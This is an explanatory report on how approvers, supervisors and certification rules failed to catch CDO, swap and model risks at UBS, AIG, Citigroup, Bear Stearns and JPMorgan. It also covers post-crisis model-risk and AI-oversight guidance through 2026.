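Some of the hedges covered very little. In trades that UBS called AMPS, the bank bought protection against only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses, or $20 million to $40 million on a $1 billion tranche. If the tranche fell by 43 percent, the bank would lose $430 million and recover less than a tenth of it, but until then it would report zero exposure. Other hedges came from specialist insurers that had guaranteed many CDOs, so the events that made UBS need the insurance would also make the insurers less able to pay.

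UBS approved CDOs and AMPS trades one at a time and fairly late in the process, which made it harder to see how much the bank was accumulating. It began approving an AMPS trade only after it had bought or kept the tranche that the trade was meant to hedge. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission says this may have made approval of the tranche "a kind of 'fait accompli'". An approver who refused the hedge at that stage would have left the bank with the same tranche and less protection.

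UBS had a separate review process for approving new kinds of business. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought the AMPS trades were large enough to need this review, and that the review might have led to a cap on their total face value. Staff were preparing one in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed. Most business lines had no such cap, so each approval could be reasonable on its own while the total grew to $50 billion.

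UBS's systems produced a great deal of information but gave no early warning about subprime risk, and risk managers had too little data on basic facts such as when lenders had made the mortgages. The bank's own research department published evidence that the mortgage market was getting worse and gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But even its analysts did not expect triple-A securities to suffer, so someone who read all their work would still have needed to ask what bad mortgages would do to a CDO.

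UBS's internal auditors came closer to recognizing the risk. While examining losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, a fund business that UBS had set up and then closed, they told a risk committee that the lower tranches of a CDO could disappear suddenly in a falling market, leaving the triple-A tranche exposed. The committee ordered a detailed study of whether the investment bank had similar positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

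UBS was strict about obvious risks and repeatedly rejected requests to lend more to heavily indebted companies. It preferred securities because it thought it could sell them quickly, and its CDO desk was convinced that it could sell or hedge $50 billion of super-seniors at short notice. The bank had considered harsher assumptions in its stress tests but discarded them as unrealistic.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk controllers at UBS had recognized the danger and deliberately ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely to earn bigger bonuses. Bonuses may still have been part of the motive, because a manager can want a bonus and also believe that a trade is safe. The commission relied partly on UBS's own inquiry and had itself missed the risks, so neither it nor the bank had much reason to look for a scandal.

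But UBS's investments support the finding. In the second quarter of 2007 the bank was still adding super-seniors, and the managers responsible considered asking for higher limits to add more. The desk had a strong incentive, since it could borrow cheaply from the parent bank and book the small difference between what the super-seniors earned and what it paid to borrow as profit. It could act on that incentive without knowing the positions were dangerous, because the bank's measures showed almost no risk. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission still concluded that UBS had broken its legal duty to conduct its business properly, but took no action against individuals.

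### AIG's model of final losses

AIG's Financial Products unit sold credit default swaps on the tranches that brought the company down, most of which AIG never owned. Gary Gorton, a finance professor who consulted for AIG, designed the model that the unit used to judge these deals. The model used large amounts of historical data to estimate the chance of default. The unit wanted deals in which losses would almost certainly never reach the tranche it was insuring.

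Crossing Wall Street's *The Fall of AIG*, which reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* article, lists two other ways AIG could lose money. The buyers of the swaps could typically demand collateral, meaning cash or securities held as a guarantee, if the insured tranches fell in price or a rating agency downgraded AIG. AIG also had to record a loss in its accounts whenever the market value of its swaps fell.

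Suppose AIG insures a $1 billion tranche, and nervous investors push its price down to $800 million. This can happen without any of the underlying borrowers defaulting. If the contract requires AIG to cover the whole fall, it must hand over $200 million. If the tranche eventually pays in full, AIG gets the money back. Gorton's model would have been right about this deal, since the final loss is zero, but AIG might have run out of cash in the meantime. Specialist bond insurers sold similar protection without this danger, because insurance rules barred them from paying before losses occurred.

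Gorton told AIG's investors in December 2007 that the models were "all extremely simple", according to Newser. At the same event, AIG's chief executive expressed "a very high level of comfort" and said that every deal had gone through the models. According to the *Journal* article, AIG knew that the models did not cover collateral calls or write-downs, and its executives, not Gorton, decided which swaps to sell and how to price them. *How AIG Failed* (Salmon, 2008) concludes that AIG had only ever asked Gorton to work on the risk of default. If so, the models covered what AIG had asked for, and the mistake was to treat their results as an assessment of the whole deal.

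Gorton's part in approving deals is less clear. Forster, a London executive of the unit, says the first approval came from the people who originated the deals, particularly Gorton and the salesman Alan Frost (Forster 2010). But Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, says a credit officer first made an independent analysis, Gorton then worked on the deal with the unit's analysts, and AIG's parent company reviewed every transaction (Cassano 2010). He also claimed that no deal could go ahead without the parent's specific approval (Life Insurance International). Each man had a reason to stress the role of others, since Forster was distancing himself from the American deals and Cassano was sharing responsibility with the parent company. Even if Cassano is right about every stage, more reviewers would not have helped if they all relied on an estimate of default.

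Some of the unit's executives did find a better answer to that question. Gene Park, a managing director, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Gorton had described the CDOs as containing only a small share of subprime and similar loans. Park asked a colleague to check, and the true share was far higher. In 2005, Park and others spent weeks investigating the mortgage market. Gorton recalled that one Bear Stearns analyst was so optimistic about house prices that he seemed "out of his mind". By February 2006, the group had persuaded Cassano to stop insuring new subprime CDOs, although the unit still completed deals already in progress.

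This was unusually good judgment, and it came before the worst CDOs were issued. But Park said that he and most others at AIG did not know that falling market prices could trigger demands for collateral. They had worried only about borrowers defaulting. They stopped writing new contracts, but AIG kept the old ones, almost entirely unhedged.

Cassano said he did know about the collateral terms. He often called the insured securities "money good", meaning they would eventually pay in full. *AIG in Hindsight* (2015) explains that this amounts to saying any fall in their price is temporary and caused by a lack of buyers. Even if that were true, AIG still had to provide collateral while it waited for prices to recover, and temporary falls could be very large.

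The demands began in July 2007, when Goldman Sachs asked for $1.8 billion and accepted $450 million for the time being, according to The Independent's *Collapse of AIG wasn't my fault, says its former derivatives boss*. Cassano objected that the market had dried up and no longer produced proper prices. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Wharton finance profs role in AIG debacle* reports that he remained confident because of the analysis Gorton had helped with, until AIG's auditors overruled him on the losses in early 2008. He then agreed to leave. AIG also lost at least $21 billion outside the swaps, in a business that lent out securities and invested the proceeds in mortgages.

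### The question each firm left out

| | What approvers asked | Their answer | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup's puts | Are the CDO's assets likely to default? | No | How would the bank cope if every buyer of the paper left at once? |
| UBS's super-seniors | How much do they add to VaR after hedging? | Nothing | How much could $50 billion of them lose? |
| AIG's swaps | Will final losses reach the insured tranche? | Almost certainly not | How much collateral must AIG provide if the price falls? |

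The questions in the last column were easier to understand than the models, and answering them did not require an estimate of default correlation. The most that Citigroup's puts could cost in cash was the amount of paper they covered. UBS could have added up the face value of its tranches. AIG could have read its contracts and worked out what it would owe if prices fell by a tenth.

But an estimate of the largest possible loss is not enough to decide whether to approve something. Banks hold many assets that could become worthless, and they can't operate by assuming that all of them will. Citigroup had a cap on its puts and a limit on the face value of its super-seniors, the kind of control that UBS lacked, and it still lost heavily. Nothing in its stress tests gave the people who set those limits reason to think that a large loss was possible.

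The missing questions also look more obvious in hindsight than they were, because before 2007 a committee could have thought of dozens of other dangers, most of which never happened. Still, people inside these firms had noticed the dangers that mattered. Citigroup's controllers wrote about the $25 billion after the bank had committed itself, and UBS's auditors raised the weakness of triple-A CDOs too late for their committee to act on it. AIG was the only one of the three where the person in charge said he had known about the problem while the unit was still selling the swaps, and he was sure the securities would pay in the end.

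## What supervisors approved, and how the rules on approval changed after the crisis

Before the crisis, supervisors mostly checked that a firm had procedures and left the firm to judge the risks. They were well placed to ask the questions that the firm's own approvers had not asked, because they could demand almost any document and their pay did not depend on how many deals went through.

### Checking that a process existed

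Citibank's supervisor was watching the bank closely when it began to write liquidity puts, which were promises to fund CDOs if nobody else would. In July 2003, the month of the first put, Citigroup settled charges that it had helped the energy company Enron manipulate its accounts. It also agreed with the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to overhaul its risk management. Charles Prince later said that problems like these took up more than half his time as chief executive.

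According to *The CDO Machine*, the OCC knew about the puts. But in its enforcement order, it looked at whether Citibank had a process for reviewing such products, not at what the puts could do to the bank's balance sheet. Citibank did have a process, so the OCC was relying on an approval committee that had cleared the puts without considering the main danger.

The rules on capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses, did not make up for this. Until 2004, Citibank could use its own models to decide how much capital to hold against the puts, and the models showed only a remote chance of having to pay. Under a new rule, the bank then had to take a tenth of the promised amount, multiply it by 20 percent because the paper was highly rated, and hold 8 percent of the result as capital. This came to 0.16 percent of the promised amount, or $40 million for all $25 billion of puts. The annual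 fee on a put could be larger than the capital held against it.

Supervisors also had a chance to warn banks about CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that supervisors had recognized early on that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk, but had concluded that Wall Street knew what it was doing. In late 2006 they completed guidance on complex structured finance, which they had begun after Enron to address deceptive deals. They left out mortgage securities and CDOs because they considered their risks fairly straightforward and well understood.

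This view was reasonable for ordinary mortgage securities, which had a long record, but not for CDOs made from their middle tranches, where a small error in the assumptions could wipe out a triple-A rating. The supervisors seem to have assumed they understood a product because it was familiar, so the extra scrutiny went to unusual deals while the largest risks were building up in common ones.

### Letting investment banks measure their own capital needs

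The SEC, the US securities regulator, went further and let the large investment banks use their own models to calculate capital. Under its standard rule, a securities firm deducted a fixed percentage of each holding's value from its capital, to allow for a fall in price. From 2004, firms that joined a voluntary program could base the deduction for market risk on VaR, multiplied by at least three. For a firm holding $1 billion of triple-A tranches, a fixed deduction of 5 percent would be $50 million. If the firm's model gave a VaR of $2 million, the deduction would be $6 million with the minimum multiplier of three.

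In return, the SEC could supervise the whole group, including parts that no regulator had overseen. Five investment banks agreed to these terms: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC was supposed to inspect each firm's risk management before letting it use the new method. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that the SEC had approved four of the five, including Bear Stearns, before finishing the inspections.

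Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008 and had to sell itself to JPMorgan, even though it had met the program's capital and liquidity requirements. One of these was to hold enough cash to survive for at least a year without unsecured loans, which have no collateral. The requirement did not account for losing secured loans as well. In March, lenders also refused to make short-term secured loans, even when the collateral was worth more than the loan and consisted of securities issued by government-backed agencies.

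The SEC's staff knew that Bear Stearns's holdings of mortgage securities had exceeded the firm's internal limits, but made no effort to have the firm reduce them. They also knew that its risk managers had at times lacked expertise in these securities, that formal reviews of its mortgage models were late, and that it was unable or unwilling to update the models as conditions changed. Yet the SEC Office of Inspector General found no record of staff discussing with Bear Stearns what would happen if the mortgage market froze while the mortgages themselves were getting worse.

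The SEC made a different mistake from the OCC. Its staff had found that the models were getting poor scrutiny, but they let the firm keep using them. Only about 13 people monitored the firms, in teams of three, and another seven carried out inspections. The subject was hard enough that the Inspector General hired a finance professor, Albert Kyle, to help with the audit.

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the program the day after the report's date. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* quotes him as saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". In a statement (SEC, 2008), he attributed the report's main findings to the agency's lack of legal authority over these groups. That may explain why staff did not order Bear Stearns to sell mortgages, but it doesn't explain the early approvals, because the SEC could have waited for its inspectors. The Inspector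 General did not claim that any of these failings had caused the collapse.

### What a chief executive's signature covered

Executives already had to certify their companies' reports personally before the crisis, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed it in 2002, after executives at Enron and other failed companies said they had not known what was in their accounts. Under section 302, the chief executive and finance chief must certify that they have reviewed each report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls over disclosure and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Under section 906, an officer who willfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can go to prison for up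 to 20 years.

These duties did little about CDOs, partly because officers only had to certify that the accounts were fair. Nobody had to certify that they knew what would happen to their CDOs if house prices fell. A bank can correctly report what it owns, using an accepted method of valuation, and still own something that will lose half its value within a year.

The certificate also depends on the officer's knowledge, so an officer who doesn't understand a product can honestly say they know of nothing wrong with it. In the first criminal trial of a chief executive under the certification rules, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth said subordinates had hidden a huge accounting fraud from him. Several of the company's former finance chiefs testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

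In 2010 Citigroup paid $75 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in 2007 by leaving the super-senior tranches and puts out of its reported subprime exposure. Its former finance chief, Gary Crittenden, paid $100,000 without admitting or denying the charges. According to the SEC, he had received the fuller figures before the announcements. The SEC did not charge Prince. Seeing the numbers increased an executive's legal risk, so the law gave executives some reason to avoid learning too much.

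The requirement to evaluate controls was meant to prevent that. But disclosure controls only get information to the people who write the report. Senior people at Citigroup did receive the full figures, and they still had to recognize what the figures meant.

### Effective challenge, and JPMorgan's new model

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its central idea was effective challenge, which means critical review by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The reviewers need the right incentives, enough competence and influence within the bank.

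Before 2008, reviewers at banks and rating agencies often lacked influence or independence. Michalek had too little influence at Moody's to stay on a client's deals when the client objected. At Bear Stearns, the risk managers were so close to the traders that the SEC Office of Inspector General doubted their independence.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank's documents also had to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its assumptions. Before using a model, a bank was to have it validated, mainly by people who had not built it and had no stake in the result. Validation meant examining the theory behind the model, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

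Events at JPMorgan tested these ideas within a year. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, ran a large portfolio of credit derivatives from London. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the bank's VaR above its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million while the office waited for a replacement VaR model. The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. Its traders then made the portfolio much bigger, and it lost about $6.2 billion that year.

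In January 2013, a task force of the bank's managers reported that the person who built the model had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he got. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. The reviewers thought this was likely to produce mistakes, but they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did.

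The reviewers also accepted limited back-testing, which compares past VaR figures with actual gains and losses. They didn't compare the new model's results with the old one's, because they assumed a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. The office was over its limit and wanted the approval quickly, and the task force found that the reviewers had been under some pressure to hurry.

After the losses, the bank found a mistake in one of the spreadsheets. To measure how much a rate had moved, the modeler meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives a movement of 9.5 percent. Dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8 percent. The mistake halved the measured movement wherever it occurred, which made the portfolio look safer.

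Anyone who knew school arithmetic could have understood this error by looking at the right cell. But the task force could not tell when the error had entered the spreadsheet, or whether it affected every instrument. The reviewers may have approved a version that did not contain it. In that case, a closer reading before approval would not have found the error, and only automation or later monitoring could have helped.

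In May 2012 the bank returned to its old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. But a correct figure might not have stopped the traders. In its 2013 report on these trades, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Around the end of February, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was almost exactly right. A senior risk manager in the office wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The OCC received regular reports showing many of the breaches and the change of model, but did not investigate them at the time.

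Unlike many firms before the crisis, JPMorgan had a separate review group with specialist staff, and the group recorded its doubts. It found a real weakness in the model, but the review failed because the group approved the model anyway and had no way to make sure anyone fixed it. The guidance was less than a year old, and a single case can't show how well it worked elsewhere. Successful reviews are also less likely to be noticed, because they don't end in famous losses.

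### Certifying a securitization

In August 2014 the SEC adopted new rules for asset-backed securities that issuers sell to the public through a fast form of registration. Issuers had previously needed an investment-grade rating to use this registration. The SEC replaced that requirement with several others, including a certificate for each offering from the chief executive of the depositor, the company that puts the loans into the pool.

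The signer certifies that they have reviewed the prospectus and are familiar, in all material respects, with the loans, the structure and the main contracts. They also certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the prospectus contains no material falsehoods and gives a fair picture of the assets and risks. They must also certify that there is a reasonable basis to conclude that the deal is structured to produce enough cash to make the promised payments to investors, though they don't guarantee that it will.

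This certificate came closer than any earlier one to covering what signers before 2008 had failed to ask. The signer must be familiar with the structure, not just unaware of any falsehoods, and the certificate's last statement concerns how the security will behave. To sign honestly, an executive would have to ask someone what happens to the cash if many borrowers default at once. The SEC had considered stronger wording, but issuers objected that it would make the signer a guarantor.

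The rule has two large gaps. First, it doesn't require a certificate for private sales, and banks sold most CDOs, the securities whose ratings failed most badly, privately to professional investors. Second, the depositor is usually a subsidiary that exists only to issue securities. Its chief executive may be a middle-ranking officer of the bank, who probably knows the deal better than the head of the bank would but has less power to stop it.

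### Making one manager responsible

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In response, Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager before they start, and each has a written statement of their areas of responsibility. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take.

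Ignorance is a much weaker defense here than under Sarbanes-Oxley, because a manager who did not know about a problem may still have failed to take reasonable steps to find out. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement before the regime began, so the regulator must now prove that they did not. A separate criminal offense, with a maximum sentence of seven years, covers a decision that causes a bank to fail. It applies only if the manager knew of that risk when making the decision, so ignorance is still a defense to this charge.

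A case about software shows what reasonable steps can mean. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, built and run by a company in the same group. The system failed, and many customers couldn't use their accounts, some for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, partly because he had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready without getting enough evidence that it was.

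The regulator expected Abarca to test the supplier's claim before passing it on to the board, not to read the code. This standard has an advantage over a rule that depends on personal understanding, because a senior person can meet it even when the material is far too long to read. Its weakness is that regulators decide what was reasonable after something has gone wrong, and few of these cases have ended in a penalty.

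### Little evidence that signatures improve quality

Very little research shows whether personal certification leads to better decisions. The best-known studies use a 2002 SEC order that made the heads of large American companies certify their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared companies that certified on time with those that did not, and found that the market hardly reacted. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at 42 bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percent.

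Both results can be true if investors learn more from certification at banks, which are harder to judge from outside than other companies. Both studies measure what investors thought of the signature, not whether it made the accounts more accurate. The banks in Hirtle's study were among the largest in the country, and several lost heavily a few years later.

Researchers studying company accounts have trouble separating the effect of executives' signatures from the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley, which also changed the rules for auditors and internal controls. Cohen, Dey and Lys found in 2008 that after the law, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but made more use of real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to reach profit targets. If certification contributed to this shift, it improved the accounting that executives had to sign for but moved some of the manipulation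 into business decisions.

The main evidence on the British regime is a review that the Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2020. About 95 percent of the firms in its survey said the regime was having a good effect on behavior, but firms have an obvious reason to answer favorably when their own regulator asks about its rules. None of this work measured whether the people who signed understood more than they would have otherwise.

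### The guidance in force in December 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry, and advances in modeling. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents withdrawn at the same time, including the OCC's handbook for examiners on model risk management. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) describes the new guidance as explicitly non-enforceable and narrower than SR 11-7.

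| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | No size threshold | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
| Models covered | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods; simple arithmetic excluded |
| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence and standing |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |
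| Documents | Detailed enough for an outsider to understand the model | "Adequate" |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Bank that does not comply | Examiners could criticize it | No criticism for that alone |

Effective challenge has survived almost unchanged. The more important loss is the standard for documents. Under the new guidance, documents should help a bank continue operating and track recommendations and exceptions, but they are no longer expected to make the model understandable to a newcomer. The last row is less drastic than it looks, because SR 11-7 was also guidance and not law. Supervisors can still act if poor model control leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

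The new text would probably not have made JPMorgan's review stricter. It allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, if the people concerned know the model's limitations and the bank considers extra controls. An office that had just exceeded its VaR limit could have claimed such a need. Its exclusion for simple spreadsheet arithmetic would not have exempted JPMorgan's model, which was a statistical model run on spreadsheets. But a reviewer focused on the statistics could easily have missed the faulty division.

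The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other kinds of AI model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still apply their general risk management to the excluded systems. In the notice accompanying the guidance, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to ask "in the near future" for public comments on banks' use of AI, but they do not appear to have done so by early December.

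Whether the guidance covers AI-written code depends on what the code does. A VaR model written by an AI system is still a statistical model, so the guidance on validation and effective challenge should apply to it. If the system writes ordinary software, such as a program that moves payments between accounts, the guidance covers neither the system nor the program, because it also excludes software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. An error in the payments program could still be very expensive.

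The OCC has partly filled this gap for the banks it supervises. On 4 November 2026, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's current term for all AI, announced a framework to help examiners assess generative and agentic AI. The framework, OCC (2026), ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a system could do, regardless of its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach would have helped before 2008, when super-senior tranches got little attention because each looked so safe.

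But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and most of its suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Examiners elsewhere are at a similar stage. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

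Charles River Associates (2026), another consultancy, finds that countries' approaches to model and AI risk are moving further apart. Britain has connected the two kinds of reform. Under principles that took effect in May 2024, a bank that uses its own models to calculate capital is expected to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk management.

In the United States, the OCC's framework leaves open what a person must do to approve an AI system's work. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a "human on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The first definition doesn't specify how much of the output the reviewer must understand, although examiners may also look at how well the bank can explain and test the system. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework,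 and according to a footnote, the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". The footnote doesn't name the person or describe what they checked.

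## What data on ratings, pay and investors' papers say about ignorance as the cause

The rules that followed the crisis are mostly based on the assumption that people who understood these products would have refused to approve them. Researchers have proposed three other explanations for the losses, namely that nearly everyone expected house prices to keep rising, that people profited from loans and ratings they knew were bad, and that specialists knew their model was flawed but used it anyway. To the extent that these are right, better-informed approvers would still have approved the products.

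### A shared belief about house prices

Foote, Gerardi and Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, make a detailed case for shared belief in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012). They base it on twelve facts from loan records, market history and reports that banks wrote for investors before the crash.

Several of the facts concern the loans. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84 percent owed the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, so rising payments on adjustable-rate mortgages did not cause the wave of defaults. Most of the risky loans made before 2006 had turned out well for both borrowers and lenders. Few of the loan types were new, and government mortgage policy had changed little since 1990.

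The financial products were also old. Lenders were selling their loans to outside investors by the 1950s, Salomon Brothers arranged the first private mortgage security in 1977, and bankers invented the CDO in the early 1990s. Investors had plenty of data, understood the risks and were optimistic about house prices. When prices fell, firms inside the mortgage business lost the most, and outsiders who had bet against it gained the most. Triple-A mortgage securities mostly held up, but triple-A CDOs mostly did not.

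The age of these products is weaker evidence that investors understood CDOs than that they understood mortgage securities. Banks began putting subprime tranches into CDOs only in 2000, so an investor could have known CDOs for a decade without seeing one full of subprime tranches go through a bad housing market.

The claim about data is stronger. Prospectuses showed how many borrowers had weak credit scores or small down payments, and issuers then published monthly figures on every loan. Lenders even used codes to show what they had not checked. "SIVA", for example, meant the lender had verified the borrower's assets but not the income the borrower stated.

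Foote and colleagues also reproduce a forecast that Lehman Brothers analysts published in August 2005. It gives the losses on a pool of new subprime loans for five possible paths of house prices.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Unnamed | Up 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
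| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts knew how bad a meltdown would be. Their meltdown scenario projected a 17.1 percent loss on the loans. The Atlanta Fed (2013) points out that a loss of this size means more than a third of the loans end in foreclosure, if lenders recover half the money after each one. House prices then fell further than in the scenario, and by 2012 forecasters expected losses of about 22 percent on similar loans.

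The mistake was in the probabilities. Lehman's probabilities give an expected loss of 6 percent. Raising the chance of a meltdown to 50 percent, and lowering the other probabilities in proportion, increases the expected loss to 11.3 percent. An investor who would have bought the security could therefore decide against it without learning anything new about it.

Other banks' analysts thought much the same. A 2005 UBS presentation was subtitled "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices", and until the autumn of 2007 JPMorgan's analysts kept reporting signs that prices were stabilizing. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), who also studied analysts' reports from the time, concluded that analysts generally thought a fall in prices was unlikely but would be disastrous. They add that analysts using models of individual loans would have underestimated the rise in foreclosures even if they had foreseen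 the fall in prices.

Lehman had a sales motive to give low odds, because banks wrote these reports for customers and Lehman sold subprime securities. But it had lost $8.2 billion on mortgages by June 2008, which suggests that it believed its own forecast.

Other critics accept that there was a bubble but ask what caused it. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) blames the shift from securities issued through government-backed agencies to private ones, which let banks and brokers exploit the ignorance of borrowers and investors. Foote and colleagues reply that ignorant buyers normally protect themselves. Someone looking at a used car with a broken odometer offers a low price or walks away, so investors who feared hidden defects should have bought fewer mortgages, not more.

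This reply works only if buyers know that the odometer is broken. Foote and colleagues note that most buyers were professionals and that newspapers had warned about careless lending since 1990. But a professional could know that lenders were careless and still believe that a CDO's triple-A rating meant the same as a company's.

If shared belief explains the losses, teaching approvers more about the products would not have helped much. Foote and colleagues compare the crisis to an earthquake, which nobody can prevent but which kills fewer people where building codes are strict. They want a housing finance system that can survive a large fall in house prices, whether or not anyone expects one. Equitable Growth, a research organization, objects that the professionals' mistakes do not excuse the regulators who let households bet several times their wealth on a market they did not understand.

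Some evidence supports the idea of a building code. S&P's Depression-based test for mortgage securities was such a rule. Investors lost money on less than 10 percent of the triple-A mortgage securities issued in 2006, compared with about 90 percent of the triple-A CDOs.

### What mortgage specialists did with their own money

People may not believe what they write for customers, so Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at how people who worked in securitization bought and sold their own homes. They chose 400 mid-level traders and managers, mostly from large banks and lenders, from the registration list for the industry's main conference in early 2006. Using public property records from 2000 to 2010, they compared this group with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law.

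Anyone who expected a crash had good reason to sell, or at least to avoid buying a second home or a more expensive one. But in 2005 the securitization staff made about 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the stock analysts and 8 among the lawyers. In each year from 2004 to 2006, they were also slightly less likely than the stock analysts to sell a home. Over the whole period, their housing investments did significantly worse than those of either group.

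The securitization staff's average income when they bought a home rose by about 37 percent between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, while the stock analysts' rose by 16 percent. People who expected their bonuses to end would have bought more cautiously relative to their income, but Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the securitization staff did so.

Cheng and colleagues could not see whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways. The purchases also show little about what these people thought of subprime loans. A trader could expect subprime borrowers in California to default and still think that a house in Connecticut was a good investment. The study is good evidence against the idea that these people foresaw a general housing crash and hid it, but it can't show whether they understood CDOs.

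An early draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did. If so, knowing about property was more useful than knowing about mortgage securities. Executives at Bear Stearns, one of the firms most involved in subprime lending, had invested heavily in the two Bear Stearns hedge funds that failed in 2007.

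### Ratings more generous than the agency's model

Optimism about house prices does not explain why an agency would rate a CDO more generously than its own model allowed. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared, for 916 CDOs, the share that a leading agency rated triple-A with the share that the agency's main model supported. The agency often rated a larger share triple-A than the model supported, and the difference was largest for the CDOs where the model supported the smallest share.

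Suppose the model supports a triple-A rating for 80 percent of one CDO and 65 percent of another, but the agency approves 80 percent for both. The weaker CDO then has 15 percentage points more triple-A debt than the model supports, and the bank can sell the same share of each CDO as triple-A.

A committee can have good reasons to depart from a model, such as a strong manager or a contractual protection that the model leaves out. But Griffin and Tang found that the likely reasons did not explain the committees' adjustments well. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. If the committees had been correcting the model's mistakes, those CDOs should have done about as well as the others.

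These figures cover one agency and cannot show what its analysts were thinking. But they fit the evidence from Moody's that managers feared losing market share. An agency could discourage this kind of adjustment by publishing the model's result beside the rating and explaining any difference.

But even ratings that followed the model exactly would have been too high, because the agencies assumed far too little correlation between mortgage tranches. Foote and colleagues point out that issuers paid for the ratings of both mortgage securities and CDOs, but only the CDO ratings failed so badly. Fees alone can't explain that difference, though they may have mattered more for CDOs because analysts had so little data to challenge a convenient number.

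### The argument that fraud drove the crisis

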